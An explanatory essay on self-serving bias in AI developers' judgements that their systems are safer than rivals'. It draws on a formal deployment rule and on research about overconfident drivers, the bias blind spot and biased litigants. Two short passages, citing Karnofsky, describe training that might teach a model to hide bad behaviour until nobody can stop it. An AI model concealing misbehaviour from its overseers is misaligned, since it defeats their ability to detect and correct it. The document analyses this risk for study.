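# Self-serving bias in AI developers' judgements that their systems are safer than their rivals'

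## The comparison behind a decision to deploy, and how bias enters it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to deploy, whether to customers or inside the company. Deploying too soon could do great harm, but holding back could let a less careful rival take the lead, and the harm might then happen anyway. A developer therefore has to compare its own system with systems it cannot inspect, and it has a large stake in the result. This makes the judgement obviously vulnerable to self-serving bias, the tendency to reach conclusions that favour oneself, usually without noticing.

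Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, called this choice the deployment problem. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked on its safety policy. He pictured developers as racers crossing a minefield. Everyone wants to be ahead, anyone who hurries can set off a mine, and one mine could endanger them all. In theory, a developer should deploy if holding back carries more risk than going ahead. But Karnofsky noted in a footnote that applying this rule requires knowing how safe the developer's own system is, how dangerous its rivals' systems are and how soon they will arrive, all of which are hard to assess. He expected that developers would find it easy to lean towards "My systems are safer than others'; I should go for it."

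Karnofsky also explained why a developer may not know how dangerous its own system is. Developers can train bad behaviour out of a model by penalising it, but the same training might teach the model to hide the behaviour until nobody can stop it. He named this problem after King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still held power over them. Making a system safe enough to sell might also take far less work than making it safe against catastrophe, so a clean commercial record is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. A developer usually knows even less about its rivals' systems, because it sees their products and published reports but not their unpublished tests.

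Thin evidence leaves room for motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one wants. A safety team might scrutinise a worrying test result until it finds a flaw in the test, but accept a reassuring result on first reading. This can happen without anyone lying or being aware of the bias. The likely result is overplacement, which means rating oneself higher relative to others than the facts warrant, as drivers do when most of them call themselves safer than average. Overplacement differs from overestimating one's absolute performance, and the two affect a decision to deploy quite differently.

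### The rule in symbols

Let *a* be the probability that the developer's own system causes a disaster. Let *b* be the probability that the rival's system causes one if the rival gets ahead, and *h* the probability that the rival does get ahead if the developer waits. Suppose also that deploying displaces the rival completely, so that the rival's system never gets the chance to do harm. Going ahead then carries a risk of *a*, and waiting carries a risk of *h* times *b*. The developer should deploy when

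*a* < *h·b*

Since *h* is a probability, *h·b* cannot exceed *b*. The condition therefore fails whenever the developer's system is as dangerous as the rival's, even if the rival is certain to arrive. Under this rule, a developer has a case for going first only if its own system is safer by a margin that depends on *h*. At *h* = 0.6, its risk must be below 60% of the rival's.

Now suppose that the developer understates its own risk by a factor *k* and overstates the rival's by a factor *m*. It compares *a/k* with *h·m·b*, which amounts to deploying when

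*a* < *k·m·h·b*

In this example, two systems are equally dangerous, with *a* and *b* both at 10%, and *h* is 0.6. The table shows how the decision changes as the errors are added, with *k* = 1.5 and *m* = 4/3.

| The developer's estimates | Own risk | Rival's risk | Risk of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 10% | 10% | 6% | Hold |
| Own risk understated | 6.7% | 10% | 6% | Hold |
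| Rival's risk overstated | 10% | 13.3% | 8% | Hold |
| Both errors | 6.7% | 13.3% | 8% | Deploy |

Neither error alone is enough to reverse the decision here, but their effects multiply, and the developer deploys once *k·m* passes 5/3, or about 1.67. An inflated *h* also favours deployment. A developer that is out by a factor of 1.2 on each of the three quantities estimates its own risk at 8.3%, the rival's at 12% and *h* at 0.72. It then compares 8.3% with 8.6% (0.72 × 12%) and deploys. None of these estimates would look outrageous, given how little anyone knows about such quantities.

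The decision depends only on the product of *k* and *m*, so overplacement affects it differently from plain overestimation. A developer that halves every AI risk, including its rival's, has *k* = 2 and *m* = 1/2. It badly underestimates the danger but reaches the same decision as an unbiased developer. Another developer might overestimate every risk, putting its own at 20%, twice the true figure, and its rival's at 40%, four times the true figure. It then weighs 20% against 24% and deploys. A company can therefore express real alarm about its own technology and still have the bias.

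Absolute risk is the total risk that a model poses, here *a*. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, and it equals *a* − *h·b* if the baseline is the world in which the developer waits. In the example, the true marginal risk is plus 4 percentage points, but the developer with both errors estimates it at minus 1.3 and would sincerely report that its model makes the world safer. That belief could also affect its work on safeguards, the measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Safeguards take time, and a developer that already sees its model as a net gain for safety has less reason to work on them.

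Now suppose the rival has the same true risk and makes the same two errors. It also estimates a 6.7% risk from deploying and 8% from waiting, so it deploys too. Each company expects to displace the other, but neither does. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. That is more than three times the 6% that an unbiased developer would have faced by waiting. If both companies had waited, the risk in this simple set-up would have been zero.

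### What the rule leaves out

Full displacement is a generous assumption, because AI companies sell competing models side by side and one launch seldom removes another company's product. If deploying removes only a share *d* of the danger from the rival, the condition for deploying tightens to roughly *a* < *d·h·b*. At *d* = 0.5, even the developer that makes both errors compares 6.7% with 4% and holds off. A company that argues for going first on safety grounds therefore needs to show both that its system is safer and that launching it will keep the rival's out of use.

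Another omission makes waiting look safer than it is. If no rival overtakes it, the developer that waits will presumably deploy later, with a system that is safer but not perfectly safe. David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes the chance of a safe system as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ the speed of learning, so each extra month of waiting adds less safety than the one before. Suppose waiting cut the developer's own risk from 10% to 5%. The developer in the example has a 40% chance of deploying later, so the risk of waiting would rise from 6% to 8%. That is still below 10%, so the unbiased developer still waits. The rule also takes no account of profit, or of the good that a model might do.

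The formula's biggest simplification is to treat *h* as a fixed number, although rivals react to each other. Karnofsky imagined two companies that would each love to move slowly but worry that the other will get there first. For such a pair, *h* is high only because each expects the other to go ahead. A merger or a credible agreement to wait would lower *h* and remove the case for deploying. Conversely, a developer that takes today's *h* as given and speeds up raises the *h* that its rival will use.

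By 2025 Karnofsky thought this picture fitted the AI industry badly. In an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many of the players do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or perhaps do not care about them. He said Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have better odds of winning and an easier time recruiting. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

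If Karnofsky is right, *h* is close to constant for any single careful developer, and the simple rule is less naive than it looks. He may well be right about some rivals. But a careful company that wants to compete would be glad to find his argument true, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, a co-founder and the company's president, as 80,000 Hours notes in introducing him. His stake does not show that he is wrong, but it does mean that his estimate of *h* needs the same outside check as any developer's estimate of *a* or *b*. His estimate is unusually hard to check because it concerns what rivals would do if a leading company left the race.

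### Why fear of disaster can speed a developer up

Tan shows how confidence in its own safety can lead a developer that takes catastrophe seriously to deploy rather than hold back. In his model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system turns out safe, wins a prize worth *V*. If the system turns out unsafe, both players each lose *D* in the resulting catastrophe, including the one that did not deploy. When the two players are equally safe, *D* therefore lowers the payoffs from leading and following by the same expected amount, and it cancels. A player then deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability that a system turns out unsafe, however large *D* is.

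Tan then lets a player believe that its own system is safer than the rival's. In the symbols of the deployment rule, leading now beats following by an extra

*D* × (*b* − *a*)

which he calls the saviour premium. The prize that makes deployment worthwhile drops to (*I* − *D*(*b* − *a*))/(1 − *a*). The larger the catastrophe that a player has in mind, the further the threshold falls, so the players with the strongest reason to rush are those who fear disaster most and trust themselves most. The mistaken estimates from the worked example, 6.7% and 13.3%, give a sense of scale. If *D* is ten times *I*, the prize that justifies deployment falls from 1.11 times the cost to 0.36 times the cost. If *D* is fifteen times *I*, it falls to zero, and the player would deploy a system that earned it nothing.

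The premium is justified if the rival is certain to deploy and its system really is more dangerous, because going first then reduces the expected damage by exactly that amount. But two rivals can easily each believe that their own system is the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Tan also assumes that the loser gets nothing and that the rival always deploys if the player does not (*h* = 1), both of which favour a rush. His algebra gives the direction of the effect but not its size in the actual industry.

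### Too many deployments without any bias

Tan calls this rush a "unilateralist's curse", a term that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) coined for something narrower in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered a group of people who all want the common good and any one of whom can take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value, and the estimates scatter around the truth, too high as often as too low. The step goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive, so a harmful step is taken whenever one person's error is large enough to make it look beneficial, even if the group's average estimate is very accurate.

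If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging their system safe enough, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If five developers each have a 20% chance of making this error, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With two developers it is 36%, and with ten it is 89%. These figures hold even if no developer is selfish or biased. If wishful thinking raises each developer's chance of error from 20% to 30%, the figure for five developers rises from 67% to 83%.

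Bostrom and colleagues liken the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the goods. Similarly, the first developer to deploy will tend to be the one that most underrated the danger. An investigator who finds that the first company to deploy had been too optimistic therefore cannot conclude that it deceived itself, because random errors in honest estimates would lead to the same finding.

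The model fits AI developers only loosely. It assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it, but a developer with better safeguards may do less harm by deploying, and rivals disagree about whose safeguards are better. It also assumes that developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance for five developers would be 20% rather than 67%.

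One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is close to the deployment decision. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime bomb programme, having come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the terms of the rule, he had put *h·b* too high and *a* too low. Rotblat had no product to sell, so fear of an enemy may be enough to bias both estimates in the same direction as self-interest would. Bostrom and colleagues think it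 is perhaps too soon to say whether his decision was wrong.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity": people in this position should become less likely to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can pool their evidence, or leave the decision to a majority vote or to one member, who can be chosen arbitrarily. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true value of the step and the errors in judging it have the same spread, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation above zero for two people and a full standard deviation for four. A developer that followed this advice would have to suppose that every rival had looked at a comparable system and held back, and then ask whether it still trusted its own estimate.

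Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise two objections to deciding by vote. The first is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who acted against the majority. A vote among his peers, for example, would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. The second is that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who chose not to acquire the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. This objection applies to AI because a vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who had judged frontier models too dangerous to build.

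### Three explanations for a claim to be safer

A company that says its systems are safer than its rivals' may be right. It may be making the claim to win customers, recruits or friendlier regulation, whether or not anyone inside believes it. Or people inside may believe the claim because they want it to be true, and only this last explanation is self-serving bias. Different explanations can apply to different people in the same company, since the executive who repeats a claim may not be the researcher who first made it.

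A single company's claim to be the safest doesn't show whether the company is biased, because the claim may be true. If five companies each make that claim, at least four are wrong, but the claims alone don't show which four, or whether those companies are deceiving themselves or their customers.

Other evidence can separate the explanations. A true claim should hold up when someone without a stake applies the same test to every company. A claim made for advantage will probably change with the audience, or conflict with internal documents and with what the company does when acting on the claim would cost it money. A sincere belief shaped by self-interest is the hardest to detect, because the people who hold it aren't lying and act consistently with it. The best way to detect it is to compare the judgements of people who saw the same facts and differ only in what they stand to gain.

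The explanations can also be true together. Suppose that the real risk from a developer's system is 80% of the risk from its rival's, that the developer believes the figure is 50%, and that *h* is 0.6. The developer is right that its system is safer, but it deploys when, under its own rule, the correct figure would have required it to wait.

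## Drivers who rate themselves safer than average

The best-known evidence that people overrate their own safety comes from Ola Svenson's *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981). Svenson asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to rank their driving against that of the others in the experiment. Some ranked their safety and others their skill, by choosing one of ten bands from the bottom of the group to the top. His instructions to them, reprinted in Benoît and Dubra's *Overconfidence?* (2007), acknowledged that the question was difficult because "you do not know all the people gathered here today". An AI developer has the same difficulty when it compares itself with its rivals.

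Only half of a group can be safer than its median member, but 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half. Half of the Americans put themselves among the safest 20%. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 American drivers, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On Svenson's answer scale, 93% placed themselves in the safer half and 91% in the more skilful half. On a scale with an explicit "average" option, the figures fell to 91% for safety and 78% for skill.

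Svenson's choice of a ranking matters because most drivers can't be safer than the median driver, but they can be safer than the mean if the distribution is lopsided. The blog post *Who Are You Trying to Fool?* credits Shane Frederick with observing that more than 99% of people have more legs than average. Similarly, most drivers may have fewer accidents than the mean if a few drivers have a great many.

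### How large the effect is

Psychologists call this pattern the better-than-average effect. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 124 articles covering 291 samples and about 965,000 people. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the scale point for the average person. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, about 78% of people would rate themselves above that point. Five very large samples supplied most of the participants, but the effect was about the same without them. It was also no larger among students than among other people.

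The average conceals wide differences. The table gives some of the comparisons that Zell and colleagues made, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect in the first group | Effect in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits / abilities | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Easy abilities / hard abilities | 1.10 | −0.52 |
| Good qualities / bad qualities | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| European Americans / East Asians, in the same studies | 0.98 | 0.40 |
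| Rating oneself directly against the average person / giving one's percentile | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The figure for abilities is the least robust. Under the harshest assumption that Zell and colleagues made about unpublished results, it drops from 0.51 to 0.09, while the overall effect drops only to 0.50. The difference between traits and abilities matters for AI because a company's claim to be safer can be about either. A company that calls itself more careful than its rivals is describing a trait, while one that says it can control its models better is describing an ability, which someone could test.

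The gap between cultures also closes when people rate themselves on traits such as loyalty and cooperation, on which East Asians overrated themselves as much as European Americans did. People seem to overrate themselves most on the qualities their own culture prizes. If companies behave similarly, one that prides itself on caution may be especially likely to overrate its caution.

The effect is stronger for vague qualities and for those that outsiders can't verify, probably because people define such qualities to suit themselves. One driver might define safety as keeping to the speed limit and another as having quick reactions, and each can be safer than average by their own definition. "Safe AI" is at least as open to interpretation. One developer might emphasise how reliably its models refuse dangerous requests, while another emphasises how well it protects its models' weights.

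People also seem to believe their high self-ratings. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outperform others, and in which paying people for accurate self-assessments didn't remove the effect. Self-flattery doesn't fully explain the effect, though, since people also rate their partners, their children and even randomly chosen strangers above average. This may be because any particular person seems more appealing than an anonymous group.

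### How most people can reasonably think they are above average

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that the finding that most people rate themselves better than average cannot alone show that anyone is overconfident, because people don't know exactly how good they are and a majority may have received favourable evidence about themselves.

Their 2007 paper illustrates this with three equally common kinds of driver. Over some period, a poor driver has an 80% chance of causing an accident, a middling driver 40% and a good driver none. Drivers know these figures but not which kind they are. A group of 150 would, on average, end the period like this:

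| Kind of driver | Caused an accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40 | 10 |
| Middling | 20 | 30 |
| Good | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 90 |

Of every 90 drivers with clean records, 50 are good drivers and 10 are poor ones. A driver with a clean record should expect an accident rate of 22%, against 40% for the whole population, so the 60% of drivers with clean records have sound reasons to rate themselves better than average. The poor drivers among them are mistaken, but they have reasoned correctly from what they know. Benoît and Dubra prove that in other examples of this kind, any majority short of 100% can rate themselves better than average with sound reasons.

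The same reasoning applies to a pair of rivals. Suppose two drivers with clean records compare themselves with each other, and neither knows the other's record. Each should see a 48% chance of being the better driver and a 19% chance of being the worse one, with a tie otherwise. Neither is biased, even though they can't both be better. If they then showed each other their records, each would see equal chances of being better or worse. Two AI companies that each believe they are the safer one could be in this position, and if so, exchanging evidence should bring their estimates together. If each still claimed a clear lead after seeing the same evidence, ignorance of the rival would no longer explain it.

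In the example, a clean record is informative because accidents are common. If all the accident rates were a hundred times lower, at 0.8%, 0.4% and zero, 99.6% of drivers would have a clean record and could rationally call themselves safer than average. But the record would lower a driver's expected accident rate only from 0.400% to 0.399%. An AI developer that has never caused a catastrophe is in a similar position. It can reasonably think itself very slightly safer than average on that evidence, but the deployment rule usually requires a much larger margin.

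There is also a limit to how highly a rational population can rank itself. Suppose some drivers think they have at least an even chance of being among the safest 30%. If their beliefs fit the evidence, at least half of them must be in that 30%, so they can make up at most 60% of the population. In general, if a share *x* of a rational population believes with probability *q* or more that they are in the top share *y*, then *q* times *x* cannot exceed *y*.

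Svenson's Swedish drivers pass this test, since only 51% of them put themselves among the safest 30%, but 82.5% of his American drivers did so, which fails it. The drivers in the study by Koppel and colleagues also fail, with 71% on Svenson's scale, although they were comparing themselves with drivers across their state and might have been safer than most. The test assumes that people who choose a band think they have at least an even chance of belonging in that band or a higher one. Benoît and Dubra show that if people instead report their average expectation, no pattern of answers can prove a mistake.

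A better test asks people to state or bet on their chances and then checks how they do. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, ran two such experiments with easy quizzes. In one, 129 people chose whether to bet $10 on their own score or on a draw of poker chips. About 52% preferred to bet that they would finish in the top 30% rather than take an even chance on the draw. At least half of them should have succeeded, but only a third did. A group of rational people would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

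In the other experiment, 74 students estimated their chance of finishing in the top half. Their estimates averaged 67%, although the true average has to be 50%. Most of the excess came from students with middling scores on a five-question practice quiz. They gave themselves nearly a 70% chance, but only about 40% of them made the top half. Students with perfect practice scores gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% of them made it.

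These experiments are much stronger evidence of overplacement than Svenson's survey, but they don't show what causes it. In the first experiment, Benoît and colleagues told some people that the quiz measured intelligence, which predicts income, health and long life. This should have made them keener to think well of themselves, but they bet on themselves no more often than the others. People may also bet on themselves partly because they like being in control. In the second experiment, overstating their chances by 30 percentage points cost students less than 54 cents on average, so they had little reason to be careful.

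### Hard tasks reverse the effect

The hard abilities in the table have negative figures because people tend to rate themselves too low on them. Justin Kruger (1999) found that people rated themselves below average at things like juggling and computer programming. He thought people focus on their own ability and forget that others find the task hard too. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes another study, in which students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. The other student presumably knew just as little, so a sensible answer would have been close to 50%.

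Moore and Healy showed that such errors can arise even when people weigh their evidence correctly. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they adjust their estimate of themselves part of the way towards what they have just experienced, and their estimate of others less.

Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 1. Each student feels she did terribly, but she might guess that she scored 2, in case that feeling is too gloomy. She has less evidence about the others, since her trouble could reflect her own weakness as well as the quiz's difficulty, so she might guess that they scored 3. She has overestimated her own score and still wrongly believes that she did worse than everyone else. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, the same reasoning would lead her to guess 8 for herself and 7 for the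 others. She would then underestimate her own score but wrongly believe that she did better than everyone else.

This seriously challenges the idea that AI developers will overrate their relative safety. Making advanced AI safe is hard, and a developer knows in detail which tests its model failed, what bugs its monitoring had and which deadlines cut into its safety work, but it can't see most of its rivals' failures. Suppose a developer expected a 10% risk from any frontier system, and the true risk is 30% for both its own system and its rival's. Because it has seen its own problems more closely, it might estimate 25% for its own system and 20% for the rival's. In the terms of the deployment rule, *k* is 1.2 and *m* is 0.67, so their product is 0.8 and the developer would be too reluctant to deploy.

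But the direction of the error depends on how the task seems to be going, which may differ from how hard it is. A juggler who drops the balls knows it at once. Moore and Healy assume that people's impressions of their own performance are right on average, but this may not hold for AI developers. If training teaches a model to hide bad behaviour, as Karnofsky warned it might, the developer sees good results on a task it is failing. Like the student after the easy quiz, the developer would then conclude that it is doing better than its rivals.

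A developer's comparison of itself with its rivals also depends on what it assumes about the information it lacks. It knows about all its own precautions but may know only about the ones its rivals have published, and it will hear about their most embarrassing failures from the news. It will rate its rivals as too dangerous if it assumes they have no unpublished precautions, and as too safe if it assumes they have had no failures beyond those it knows about.

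Overplacement still seems the more likely error. Safety against catastrophe is vague, morally valued and gives little clear feedback, so it is more like honesty or considerateness than juggling. But this is a judgement from analogy, and the experiments on hard tasks are a good reason not to be too confident in it. Engineers who deal with their company's failures every day may be the most likely to underrate it, while executives who mostly see summaries and passed tests may overrate it.

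### Why introspection does not reveal the bias

People tend to see bias more readily in others' judgement than in their own, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Research on it suggests that a developer will often fail to catch the error by asking its staff to examine their own judgement honestly. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described various biases to people and asked how far they and others were subject to them. Respondents rated themselves as less biased than the average American, than classmates in a seminar and than fellow travellers at an airport.

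These surveys have the same statistical weakness as Svenson's, since many respondents could have had good reasons for their answers. The follow-up studies are better evidence of bias. In one, students who had just rated themselves better than average on personal qualities read an explanation of how the better-than-average effect could have influenced them. Only about a quarter then conceded that their ratings had been too flattering, and most insisted that their ratings were accurate. In another, pairs of people were told how they had done on a test and then judged how good the test was. Those told they had done badly tended to think less of the test, and they recognised this as bias in their partner but not in themselves. A safety team would be doing something very similar if it found fault with a test its own model had failed but accepted the same test when a rival's model failed it.

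*Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (Pronin and Matthew Kugler, 2007) traced the blind spot to people's trust in introspection. People judge whether others are biased largely from what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of a biased motive. Motivated reasoning seldom leaves such signs. An executive who asks herself why she trusts her company's safeguards will probably think of the safeguards, not her shares in the company, and can then sincerely report that money played no part. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers after Pronin and Kugler taught them how much of human judgement happens outside awareness, but this doesn't necessarily mean their judgements became less biased.

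Intelligence does not protect people from this bias either. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) reported two studies, the first with 482 undergraduates. They described well-known errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked the students how likely they and others were to make them. Students with higher cognitive ability were at least as prone to the blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, and if anything slightly more so. The students also attempted problems that elicit these errors, and those without a blind spot were no better at avoiding them, which is evidence against the objection that clever people may be right to think themselves less biased. The students were not AI researchers, but the results give no reason to think that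 hiring very able people will solve the problem.

### From individual drivers to companies

AI developers differ from Svenson's drivers in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger. A driver answers from memory in a few seconds, with nothing at stake. A developer can take weeks to test a model, follow a written procedure and ask colleagues to argue against release. It can also record its predictions and compare them with what happens, as Benoît and colleagues did with their students. But its staff have money and careers at stake.

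If a hundred employees make unrelated mistakes about their company's safety, averaging their judgements will largely cancel the mistakes out. Averaging would not correct for a shared wish to see the company as the responsible one, because that wish would push most of their judgements in the same direction. Companies also compare themselves with a few named rivals, whereas Zell and colleagues left out studies that compared people with particular individuals. Other research they cite suggests that people rate themselves above particular individuals too, but that research did not cover companies.

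Internal critics are probably a company's best advantage over a lone driver, because people notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. A critic who can read the test results may find that the company has understated its own risk, which would bring *k* closer to 1. That critic can do far less about *m*, the factor by which the company overstates its rival's risk, because nobody at the company has seen the rival's unpublished tests.

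## Negotiators and auditors with a stake in the answer

Svenson's drivers each knew things about their own driving that the others did not, so many of them may have had good reasons to rate themselves highly. In a series of experiments, including those in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer removed this difference in knowledge by giving people on opposite sides of a lawsuit the same file.

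Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 98 business students. A plaintiff was suing a defendant for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and the researchers assigned students to the two roles at random. Each student read 27 pages of background, testimony and witness reports, then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment with a student on the other side. Every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff would get the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file, which was $30,560. The students did not know this figure.

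Before negotiating, the students guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if they were close. Bluffing might help them in the negotiation, but in this guess it could only lose them money or marks. Even so, among the 26 pairs who received no further help, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, a gap equal to about 70% of the actual award. In the earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice the defendants'.

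Nine of those 26 pairs (35%) failed to settle. Pairs with very different expectations were the most likely to fail. Across the whole experiment, the gap in expectations averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

Researchers can detect bias by comparing the guesses of two randomly chosen groups, but not from a single guess. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) explains that there is only one true set of odds, so if predictions differ systematically by role, at least one side must be wrong. The gap doesn't show which side is further from the truth.

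Errors of this size would matter under the deployment rule. If two sides differ by a factor of two and are equally far from the truth, each is off by a factor of about 1.4. In the example of two equally dangerous systems, a developer wrongly deploys once *k·m* passes 1.67. An error of 1.4 in only one risk estimate would not cause this mistake, but the same error in both would raise *k·m* to 2. This is only an illustration, because damages in a lawsuit are not probabilities of disaster.

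### The bias enters while people read

Preparing to bargain could have caused the plaintiffs' high guesses, since someone about to demand a large sum might talk herself into believing she deserves it. To test this, the researchers told some participants which side they would take only after they had read the file, just before the negotiation. These participants had the same reasons to exaggerate as everyone else, but according to Babcock and colleagues, they showed no self-serving bias and settled more effectively.

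So the bias seems to arise while people read the case materials, before anyone has made a demand. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. A reader who already knows she is the plaintiff will probably find the witnesses who support her more convincing, so that she believes her own claims by the time she negotiates.

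An AI developer's staff are nearly always in the position of the early-assigned group, because they know whose model was tested before they read the results. A reviewer could in principle read the results with the company's name removed and judge how dangerous the model is before learning whose it is. This would be difficult with a well-known model, and impossible for the people who built it.

The effect on settlements is less secure than the original work suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role before reading the case again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and the new data supported no effect more than they supported the original effect. The researchers still call the replication successful, partly because the self-serving weighing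 of legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements they found. That seems generous, since the result held in direction but the original effect size is not reliable.

The bias in predictions has better support. Spamann used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case as if before the US Supreme Court. Each group of three had one student speaking for the government, one for the defendant, and one acting as judge. In most terms the students learned their roles half an hour or less before a ten-minute argument. Afterwards, over 50% of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had spoken for the defendant, and the judges fell in between. More time in the role did not seem to be necessary. The gap was, if anything, smaller in a term when students had known their roles for five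 days, although that class also received different materials.

Random assignment matters particularly for studying bias at AI companies, because AI researchers choose their employers. Someone who joined a company because she thought it was the most careful will rate it that way whether or not working there has biased her. Spamann notes that practising lawyers' forecasts also favour their own clients, but lawyers partly choose whom they work for, so this might reflect their choice of case. A survey showing that each company's staff trust their own company most would therefore be much weaker evidence of bias than Spamann's classroom results, because nobody in the classroom chose a side.

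### Which remedies worked

Babcock and colleagues asked the business students in the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file. They explained in a note that people in disputes often overlook such weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge's ruling.

| | No extra task (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
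| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle. With so few pairs, though, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Based on the standard errors that Babcock and colleagues report, the exercise could plausibly have narrowed the gap by anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. They also acknowledge that participants may take cues about how they are expected to behave, and a note warning people that they tend to expect too much is a fairly strong cue. The reward for accurate guesses reduces this concern but does not remove it.

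Other remedies did little or nothing:

- In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. People expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune, which is the bias blind spot again.
- According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein and his colleagues also had people write an essay on the other side's point of view, which did not work. The article describes the listing of weaknesses as having "helped a bit".
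- Spamann reminded a random half of his students in two terms that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. He found no detectable effect.
- Engel and Glockner (2014) describe an unpublished study in which people investigated a case of university cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. They had instructions to be fair and objective, but their roles still biased their judgement.

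Landeo (2014) surveys the field in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* and concludes that the bias generally persists despite litigants' experience and attempts to remove it. Listing weaknesses is a promising exception. It may have worked because it makes people retrieve evidence they had discounted, whereas a warning or a plea for fairness leaves them with the same evidence in mind. Babcock and colleagues note that this method had already worked against other errors of judgement, such as overconfidence.

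A developer could ask its safety team to list the ways its safeguards might fail before estimating its own system's risk. This would mainly reduce *k*, the factor by which the developer understates that risk. The equivalent for *m* would be to list reasons the rival's system might be safer than it appears, which is closer to the essay that did not work. The students' lists also stayed private, so an honest list could not help an opponent. A company that has to publish its list, or might have to hand it over in a lawsuit, has reasons to keep it short.

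Loewenstein also suggested making use of the bias. People who sincerely believe they are in the right expect any fair-minded outsider to agree, so they may readily accept a third party's decision. By the same logic, a developer that really believes it is the safest should welcome a neutral body running the same tests on every company. One that claims to be safest but avoids such tests is more likely to be making the claim for advantage, though it could have other reasons for avoiding them, such as doubts about the tests or a wish to protect its secrets.

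### Auditors and hired advisers

Auditors check company accounts on behalf of people who rely on them, but the company usually pays the auditors. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

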